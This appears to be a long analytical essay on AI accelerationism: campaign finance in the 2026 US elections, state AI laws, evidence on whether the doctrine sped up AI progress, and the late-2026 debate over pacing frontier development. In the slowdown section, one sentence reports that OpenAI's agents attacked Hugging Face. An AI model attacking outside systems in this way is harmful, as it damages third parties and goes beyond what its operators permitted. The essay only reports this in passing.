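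In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and data so that AI can suggest experiments and help run them. The department hopes to double the productivity of American science within ten years. Trump's order again describes a race for technological dominance. Srnicek and Williams might approve of this large-scale state planning more than Land would.

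A few months earlier, the same administration had asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by 57 per cent, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, and the National Institutes of Health's by about 40 per cent. It wanted to protect research on AI and quantum computing. It also proposed cutting about 14 per cent from the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which runs many of the laboratories in the Genesis Mission. In December the department announced about $320 million for the mission, roughly a sixteenth of the proposed cut to the National Science Foundation.

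Congress refused most of this. It gave the foundation $8.75 billion for 2026, a cut of about 3 per cent, and slightly raised the health institutes' budget. But officials had already done considerable damage in 2025 by cancelling more than a thousand of the foundation's existing grants.

Hostility to universities and a wish to spend less on nearly everything except defence and border control explain both the cuts to biomedical research and Trump's earlier attempt, in 2017, to cut the National Institutes of Health by nearly a fifth. Metcalf thinks the best explanation for the later cuts is an unfounded belief that AI will soon replace most scientists, which would make them a direct result of accelerationist ideas. But the 2017 attempt came five years before e/acc existed, when few people expected AI to do science.

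The computer scientist Chinasa Okolo discussed acceleration and public research in a 2025 *Science* editorial, *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI*. She writes that effective accelerationists often dismiss existential risk and consider stagnation the greater danger. She proposes "public interest AI" as an alternative, in which AI is developed in line with public values instead of private interests alone, and its developers are democratically accountable.

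Anyone who fears stagnation has reason to object to the science cuts. Large language models depend on decades of work on neural networks that governments paid for when companies saw little profit in it, and many of the engineers whom the laboratories now employ were students on public grants. The National Science Foundation exists largely to fund research that companies do not expect to profit from. This weakens the answer an accelerationist could give, that private laboratories have taken over and can pay for their own research. A cut to the foundation may take twenty years to slow progress noticeably.

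### Who paid for Leading the Future

In August 2025 a16z and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million promised. A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future would back friendly politicians in both parties and follow Sacks's position on regulation. It passes most of its money to two smaller committees, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

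Almost all the money came from four donors. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which uses filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), shows receipts of $75.5 million by the end of March 2026. Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $25 million, and Brockman and his wife Anna had given $25 million between them.

Andreessen therefore supplied about a third of the committee's money. This is the only route by which a professed accelerationist provided a large part of the funding, as his firm's share of AI investment is small. His $25 million is also slightly more than Extropic and Mechanize together raised in disclosed rounds. Horowitz and Brockman each gave the same amount, apparently for different reasons. Horowitz's are more patriotic than doctrinal, and Brockman's company stood to gain from lighter rules. The committee would have been well funded without Andreessen's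 contribution.

Much of Andreessen and Horowitz's political giving went to causes other than AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, puts the pair's donations for the whole election at $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Less than half of that went to Leading the Future.

Anthropic and people worried about AI safety paid for most of the opposition. The Public First network has committees for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action, which said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Half came from Anthropic, as Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports. Anthropic had stipulated that its first $20 million not be spent on election campaigns. The nonprofit doesn't have to name its other donors, and at least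 $5.5 million in the network's committees came from people the public can't identify, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, does not have to disclose its donors. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog, complained to the FEC that Leading the Future's affiliates Think Big and American Mission were paying for nearly everything through shell companies, which hides who received the money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an investigation that traced more than $30 million to new Delaware corporations. The filings therefore show which candidate an advertisement helped but often don't show who made it.

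### Money raised and money spent

Press reports of AI money in the election differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they count different things. Leading the Future said it and its allies raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported. By April it claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Those totals include nonprofits' money, and perhaps pledges. The main committee's filings show that it had raised about $50 million by the end of 2025, and Leading the Future (2026) reported another $25.2 million for the first three months of 2026.

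Money transferred between committees is also easy to count twice. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows that $24.5 million of the $25 million Think Big raised came from Leading the Future. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* gives the network's combined receipts as $80.8 million, which seems to include $5 million that one committee sent to another. Without that transfer, the total is about $76 million.

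A post-election count in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending at $27.9 million by the industry-backed side and $44.4 million by its opponents. Gage took both figures from Transformer's tracker on 6 November. They cover independent expenditures, the money a committee spends on advertising and other campaigning for or against named candidates. Later filings support the $44.4 million figure reasonably well, but not the $27.9 million figure.

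| | Independent expenditures in filings | Total the press reported |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big | $18.5 million | |
| American Mission | $16.3 million | |
| Building the Future | $2.5 million | |
| Leading the Future network | $37.3 million | at least $54 million |
| Jobs and Democracy | $18.5 million | |
| Defending Our Values | $7.9 million | |
| Public First network | $26.4 million | more than $63 million |

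The first four rows of filings come from Citation Needed. Those for the two Public First committees come from Transformer and its *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), as of 1 December. The last column comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which uses Public First's own numbers for that network. The larger totals probably include running costs, issue advertising and state elections.

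Gage's figure of $27.9 million for Leading the Future's spending is about $9 million too low. The group spent $27.4 million on primaries alone, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and about $10 million on the general election. The tracker may have been missing most of the general-election spending when she looked, although it already showed $3.2 million for one Senate candidate.

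The Public First network accounts for $26.4 million of the opponents' $44.4 million. The remaining $18 million must have come from allies, who include the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and two groups that attack candidates with AI-industry money. The opponents spent about a fifth more than the industry's side according to the corrected figure, or nearly 60 per cent more according to Gage's numbers. Of the two main networks, Leading the Future spent more.

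Neither was among the largest spenders. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that Musk spent over $445 million on the elections and the cryptocurrency industry spent $166 million. Meta had separately spent about $1.9 million by late June, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026).

### The Bores primary

The two networks spent more on Alex Bores than on anyone else. Bores, a New York assemblyman, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Think Big spent $8.2 million opposing him, while Jobs and Democracy spent $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher in June.

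This was Leading the Future's best-known success, but the committee didn't gain a vote in Congress, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The committee also lost donors. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million, and Ron Conway, an investor and its only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again. The simplest reading of the result is as a warning to other legislators, though Bores thought the spending had mainly brought attention to AI as an issue.

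### What the November results show

Leading the Future became cautious after that. It preferred primaries in safe seats, where the primary in effect chooses the member of Congress and a modest sum can make a new candidate known. In Texas, for example, it spent $1.4 million on four Republicans, all of whom won or reached a run-off. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested general-election races.

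Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates it supported won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. This is weak evidence that its advertisements persuaded voters, because a committee that backs likely winners will have a good record even if its advertisements have no effect. Its candidates lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina.

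The most expensive of these races was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's committees spent about $5 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. About half came from Building the Future, a late addition to the network, which supports candidates who favour data centres. Graham is the only candidate Transformer lists it as backing. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

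The Democrats Public First backed mostly won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost, as did their parties' candidates in general. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans in a year of high prices and a war in Iran. The groups that campaigned against recipients of AI money claimed eleven defeats out of eleven, but nearly all their targets were Republicans. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost after one of these groups, the Guardrails Alliance, spent money against him and for his challenger. A bad year for Republicans can't explain his defeat.

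To measure the money's effect, researchers would have to compare candidates who received it with similar candidates who did not, in districts where votes had shifted the same way in other elections. Even without that comparison, the results are at least evidence that the industry's money could not protect the candidates it supported from angry voters. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

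Winning candidates may not do what donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds in Florida, who became governor-elect and came out in favour of state rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails". Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote state AI laws, will also join the House, both with help from Public First.

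### The votes on data centres

On the same day, communities in ten states voted directly on 41 local measures about data centres, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry lost 40 of the votes and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. NDTV Profit instead reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their choice, and two thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good.

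These measures could slow AI more than many safety laws, because a company can write a safety report in a few weeks, whereas a refusal to allow construction leaves it without a site for training models. Their effect depends on how easily developers can go elsewhere. Forty communities are very few in a country with thousands, and a refusal in Ohio may only move a project to Texas. If refusals spread to the places with spare electricity, delay will be harder to avoid. The residents were mostly concerned with power, water, noise and land, so the most effective resistance to acceleration may come from people whose objections have little to do with AI itself.

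### What happened to the state laws

The record in the three states that mattered most to this fight is poor for the accelerationists.

| State | Law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53, on safety at the largest AI developers | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act, on much the same subject | Signed December 2025 after amendments that weakened it, takes effect January 2027 |
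| Illinois | Rules against discrimination by AI in employment | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois | Ban on therapy by AI | In force since August 2025 |

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, in 2024 after opposition from a16z, OpenAI and several members of Congress from his own party. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms and required them to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The veto blocked the strongest rules before Leading the Future existed.

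New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order against state laws. She had obtained changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Lobbying seems to have worked better here than the threat of a lawsuit or the millions that Think Big later spent opposing Bores, the bill's author, who lost his race six months after the bill became law.

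Colorado is the best example of delay. The law that Trump criticised was due to take effect in February 2026, but the state legislature postponed it to June. The legislature did this in August 2025, four months before his order, and the industry's objections and the state's budget had more to do with the delay.

At the national level, accelerationists got rid of Biden's reporting rule, and Congress passed no safety law. They can't take much credit for the lack of a law, because Congress had not passed one under Biden either. Donors may still get the most from their money in Congress. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman Jesse Hunt pointed out after the election, so 41 senators can block it. Access to a few members of Congress can also be enough to weaken a clause.

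### Small firms and investors

Supporters of a national rule say it would mainly help small companies. Zac Moffatt, who helps direct Leading the Future, told Fox News that its candidates understand "the need for a national regulatory framework on AI". Suppose that complying with each state's AI law costs $50,000 a year in lawyers and paperwork. Complying with fifty laws would cost $2.5 million a year, which is half the budget of a start-up that spends $5 million but a negligible amount for Google. The largest companies might welcome the expense if it kept out competitors, which was Andreessen's point about the bootleggers.

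That argument holds for some state laws but not others. The Illinois rules on employment apply even to very small employers, and a company that sells hiring software across the country has to study each state's version. SB 53 applies only to developers of models trained with more computing power than almost any start-up can afford. Its main duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million a year, for whom a second safety report for New York is a trivial expense.

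Critics say that preemption serves investors. Leading the Future's donors own shares in AI companies, and those shares may be worth more if the companies don't have to pay for harm their products cause. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center called the donors "a really small group of people". Donors' interests don't determine which policy is better, however, and critics have made the same complaint about the other side. Citation Needed's *Public First* records their complaint that Anthropic may profit from rules that suit its business.

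The merits of a national rule depend on its contents. A federal law with serious safety duties could replace fifty state laws, save small firms the expense of complying with each, and still protect the public. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have given firms those savings for ten years without imposing the duties. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework. Its sincerity would be easier to judge from its response to a bill that combined preemption with outside audits and fines large enough to matter to OpenAI.

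## Whether the pace of AI changed

AI progress sped up while effective accelerationism was spreading. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. April 2024 was six months after Andreessen published his manifesto, a year and a half after ChatGPT came out, and a few months before OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It isn't possible to determine from the date alone which of these mattered.

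### What a test would need

To find out whether an event had an effect, economists look for the date it reached some people, measurements from before and after that date, and a similar group it reached less. They subtract the second group's change from the first group's, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about a month. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered as people got around the block. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman used the same method to study investment. They found that venture deals for European technology firms fell relative to those for American firms after the EU's data-protection law took effect in 2018.

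A fashionable label can also raise a company's share price. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau found that shares in companies that took internet names during the dot-com boom beat the market by about 74 per cent over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar whether or not a company did much business online.

Nobody seems to have published a similar study of accelerationism. O'Neill and colleagues write that the doctrine is influencing AI development, but they don't test the claim. It would be hard to test. Researchers can compare Italy with other countries, but e/acc offers no such comparison, because anyone with a Twitter account could read the *Notes* on the day they came out. The people who liked them most also already worked at technology companies that were going to grow anyway.

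It also helps to know how large an effect to look for. O'Neill and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. If a group adds a share *s* to the total, the field reaches each level of computing power earlier by

time gained = doubling time × log₂(1 + s)

Professed accelerationists handle about 2.5 per cent of private AI investment on a broad count, and perhaps 0.5 per cent is money that AI would not otherwise have had. With a doubling time of five and a half months, the 0.5 per cent brings progress forward by a little over a day, and the full 2.5 per cent by six days. This assumes that computing power grows in proportion to investment, and it leaves out politics and persuasion, which might count for more. No benchmark could detect a change of a few days, so a study that looked only at the overall pace of AI would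 find no effect even if the investment had done exactly what the investors hoped.

### Three dates and five trends

The doctrine has three plausible starting dates: May 2022, when the first e/acc newsletter came out; October 2023, when Andreessen published his manifesto; and January 2025, when Trump returned to office. The table shows five measures alongside these dates.

| Measure | After May 2022 | After October 2023 | After January 2025 |
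|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Same doubling time as since 2010 | Same | Data end in 2024 |
| Largest AI clusters | Same doubling time as since 2019 | Same | Data end soon after |
| Private AI investment | Fell in 2022 and 2023 | Rose in 2024 | Rose again |
| Capital expenditure of the four biggest spenders | Roughly flat in 2023 | Up by more than half in 2024 | Up by more than half again |
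| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 8 points a year | About 15 a year from April 2024 | No clear further change |

The row on clusters comes from Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, who estimated in 2025 that the performance of the largest clusters had doubled about every nine months. The private investment figures for the first two dates come from Stanford University's AI Index. The rates in the last row come from *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* by Epoch AI, which warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

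Training compute had been growing at much the same rate for twelve years before the term "e/acc" appeared. The estimate of that rate is too imprecise to rule out a modest change, since a doubling time of six months means fourfold growth a year and one of five months means more than fivefold. If the movement had raised annual growth from 4 times to 4.5 times, the published figure would still look the same.

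Rising interest rates, which hit start-ups of every kind, are a much better explanation for the fall in total investment than e/acc putting investors off. Within that total, money for generative AI grew roughly eightfold in 2023, to about $25 billion.

Only the Epoch index has a clear break, and its timing does not fit any date in the table well. The best score rose by only a point and a half between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and April 2024, so the year in which e/acc became famous was one of the slowest on record. But the scores are rough. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 125.8, with a range of about 115 to 133.

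An accelerationist could reasonably answer that models take time to build, so the effect of enthusiasm in 2023 would appear in 2024. But the delay has to be fixed in advance. If the doctrine could take anywhere from six months to two years to work, the first date covers breaks from November 2022 to May 2024, the second from April 2024 to October 2025, and the third from July 2025 to January 2027. Together these periods cover more than four years without a gap, and an accelerationist could credit the doctrine with any acceleration in that time.

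### What else could have caused the breaks

Several of the decisions behind the boom came before e/acc began in May 2022. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's errors fall smoothly and predictably as its size, training data and computing power increase. In March 2022, DeepMind showed how best to divide computing power between a bigger model and more data. These results gave companies a reason to spend a great deal on a single model, because they could estimate beforehand how good it would be. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months after e/acc began.

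ChatGPT's success explains the rush into AI in 2023 better than any manifesto. Google declared an internal emergency within weeks of ChatGPT's release and merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, sold $4.3 billion worth of data-centre equipment in the quarter that ended that month and $10.3 billion in the next. Both quarters ended before Andreessen published his manifesto.

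The best evidence suggests that reasoning models caused the break in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: Epoch's own index, METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete, a set of mathematics tests, and a coding test called WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each measure and checked how well they predicted later results that were left out of the fit. One was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date, much as Land's technocapital singularity would. On the first three measures, two straight lines did best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward-bending curves also did well on individual measures, so the data don't exclude them.

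WeirdML scores showed no acceleration. The test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not been training models for. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model for getting it right. If money or enthusiasm had simply made everybody work faster, WeirdML scores would probably have sped up too. Since the acceleration was mostly in subjects that suit this new training method, the method seems to have caused it. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a small change could have gone unnoticed.

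The break is in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. The statistical method probably explains the gap. If scores jump suddenly, a fitted line that can bend but not jump has to bend upward before the jump. Epoch AI also says that it looked for a single breakpoint, while real accelerations may be gradual.

The idea behind these models is older than e/acc too. In January 2022 researchers at Google reported that language models solve more problems if they write out the intermediate steps.

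January 2025 is the worst of the three dates for a test. On the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1. It scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, only three points behind the model OpenAI had released five weeks earlier. The next day, Trump and Sam Altman appeared together to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Anybody who found a change in early 2025 would have to separate the effect of the new government from the effects of a Chinese rival and an investment plan that companies had been preparing for months. There is little change to explain, though, because Epoch's trend for the best models is a straight line from September 2024 onwards, rising 14 points a year.

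Firms were competing throughout, so it is hard to date the effect of rivalry or to leave it out of an explanation. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks rivalry is the main cause. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money" and blames a handful of companies racing for customers and investors. His account fits the order of events well, but it doesn't explain why capability gains sped up in 2024 in particular, because the companies had been racing just as hard in 2023.

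### Did the believers' laboratories grow faster?

The most direct test would be to compare laboratories run by accelerationists with the others, but no professed accelerationist runs a leading one. Meta and Mistral come closest. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, ridiculed the fear of extinction, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has compared talk of artificial general intelligence to religion, though neither calls himself e/acc. Meta and Mistral can be compared with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose heads all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

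The table gives each company's best score on Epoch's index at the end of 2023 and on 7 May 2025, when Mistral released a new model.

| Company | Leaders' public position | End of 2023 | May 2025 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Warned of extinction | 114.6 | 144.0 | 29 |
| Anthropic | Warned of extinction | 119.2 | 141.6 | 22 |
| OpenAI | Warned of extinction | 125.8 | 146.8 | 21 |
| Meta | Dismissed the warning | 113.6 | 132.7 | 19 |
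| Mistral | Dismissed the warning | 118.2 | 134.9 | 17 |

Models from companies whose leaders had warned of extinction improved more. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, and it would be smaller for Google if Epoch had tested Google's strongest unreleased models from 2023. Mistral also had far less money than the others, which may help explain its smaller gain but not Meta's.

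The fuller test, which compares each company's progress before and after, gives an even odder result. Meta's best score rose by about 11.8 points a year between its two main releases of 2023, both before the manifesto, and by 11.1 a year from the second release until April 2025. OpenAI's rose by 7.2 points a year before GPT-4 and by 10.0 after it. Meta therefore slowed by 0.7 points a year while OpenAI sped up by 2.8. This 3.5-point gap is not credible evidence that a dismissive attitude to AI risk slowed Meta, because Meta's first period lasts less than five months, and reasoning models, which Meta was late to adopt, explain the later difference much better than attitudes to risk do.

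The ranking within the cautious group is the same for revenue growth. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Anthropic's leaders talk most about the danger, but the company also started from a much smaller base and sold mainly to programmers just as they began to pay for AI.

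### The people who feared AI

Some critics think that people worried about AI risk did more to speed up AI than any accelerationist did. The Spanish technology site Xataka points out that DeepMind found its first investor, Peter Thiel, at a conference organised by people around Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that former OpenAI employees convinced of the danger founded Anthropic with money from effective altruists. The founders of both companies argued that somebody was going to build the technology, so it had better be them.

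Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, which he feared. Elon Musk helped start OpenAI in 2015 partly because he didn't trust Google with what DeepMind was building, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer turned campaigner on AI risk, led Anthropic's first investment round, of $124 million, in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then effective altruism's most famous donor, led the second, of $580 million, in April 2022. Together, the two rounds raised $704 million before e/acc published its first newsletter, thirty times what Extropic and Mechanize later raised in disclosed rounds.

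People worried about AI also did some of the key research. The 2020 results on scaling came from a team at OpenAI that included Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who all later co-founded Anthropic. In 2017 Amodei and Legg helped invent a method for training AI on people's judgements of its answers. They meant it as safety research, and it later helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough for the public to use.

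This evidence is far better than anything on the accelerationist side, because it includes names, dates and sums of money. But here too, nobody knows what would have happened without those people and that money. The money was well under 1 per cent of private AI investment in 2021 and 2022, so by the arithmetic used above it brought AI forward by hardly any time. The case therefore rests on what the companies did with the money, and some of that would have happened anyway. Google's researchers invented the transformer without Yudkowsky's help. Paul Christiano, another inventor of the 2017 training method, argued in 2023 that others would soon have found something similar.

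Google had a capable chatbot by 2021 but kept it from the public until OpenAI forced it to compete. If OpenAI had not existed, the race that began with ChatGPT might well have started a year or two later. That delay is a guess, but it is much longer than the day or week that accelerationist investment could account for.

But the cautious laboratories sometimes delayed releases. OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to put it on sale. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company pushes its rivals to be careful too. He asks people who turn down a job at another company to tell it which of Anthropic's safety practices led to their decision. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates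 the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks current safety work is badly inadequate, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is running two races at once and draws others into both.

### Trying to slow down in 2026

Warnings from the people in charge of AI development did not slow it in 2026. Amodei, a leading advocate of caution, had seen no point in the pause that campaigners asked for in 2023. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and compares studying them to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Accelerationists campaigned against the pause, but they can't claim much credit for stopping it, because even Amodei did not want it.

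By September 2026 he had changed his mind about the timing. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He asked for outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democratic countries, and then an agreement with China. He hoped these steps would gain an extra year or two. Employees at the leading laboratories had already signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints in full with its 1,224 signatures. The letter asks the American government to support work on the tools that a slowdown would need, but leaves open whether to use them. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

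Surprisingly, the heads of rival companies agreed with Amodei. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all did, while David Sacks questioned his motives. OpenAI had already paused some training for about two weeks over the summer, and it paused more in September. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk's company had raised $20 billion to build faster, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The governments were less supportive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

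On 5 November, METR published its findings from eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, and faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Anthropic, which had called most loudly for a slowdown, had therefore made about two years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in the previous year. METR's researchers were still collecting data when Amodei published his essay.

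According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though that share is also very uncertain. If it is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and everything else, from new ideas to friendlier politics, accounts for 0.18.

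Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a post in which McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that the details could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That worry is sensible for someone who wants a slower race, but it also fits Anthropic's commercial interests. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

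In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that the released models alone are consistent with one large jump and an otherwise constant rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Any test of the doctrine that relies on public scores may therefore miss the newest part of the trend.

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay and announced some limits on Anthropic. The company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and stopped the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It will also wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it for research on more capable ones. He wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

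Six weeks is a long time for competing American laboratories, which are seldom more than a few months apart. But even if every laboratory had stopped for six weeks, the gap would be difficult to find in the data. Epoch's index rises 14 points a year, or about 1.6 points in six weeks, and the margin of error on a single recent model is often three points or more either way.

The 14-day wait is smaller still. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He imagines six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a decisive level of ability. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, about the extra time Amodei asked for in September. The real delay would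 be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks the job needs many years. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

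Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, repeated a familiar accelerationist complaint that Amodei spends pages on how to make AI trustworthy and none on the officials who would control it. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that he called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Other accelerationists saw no conflict between pacing and speed. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) had already argued for Amodei's side with the line "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". If that counts as accelerationism, knowing that someone is an accelerationist is no longer enough to predict whether they support pacing.

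Investors did not seem to mind the delay. According to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026), Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have thought six weeks was too short to cost much, or taken the essay as a sign that the next model would be strong.

Google, whose AI chief had supported the September call, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If customers waiting for the next Claude choose Gemini instead, Anthropic will have slowed itself much more than it has slowed the field. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, which would give Google more time to catch up.
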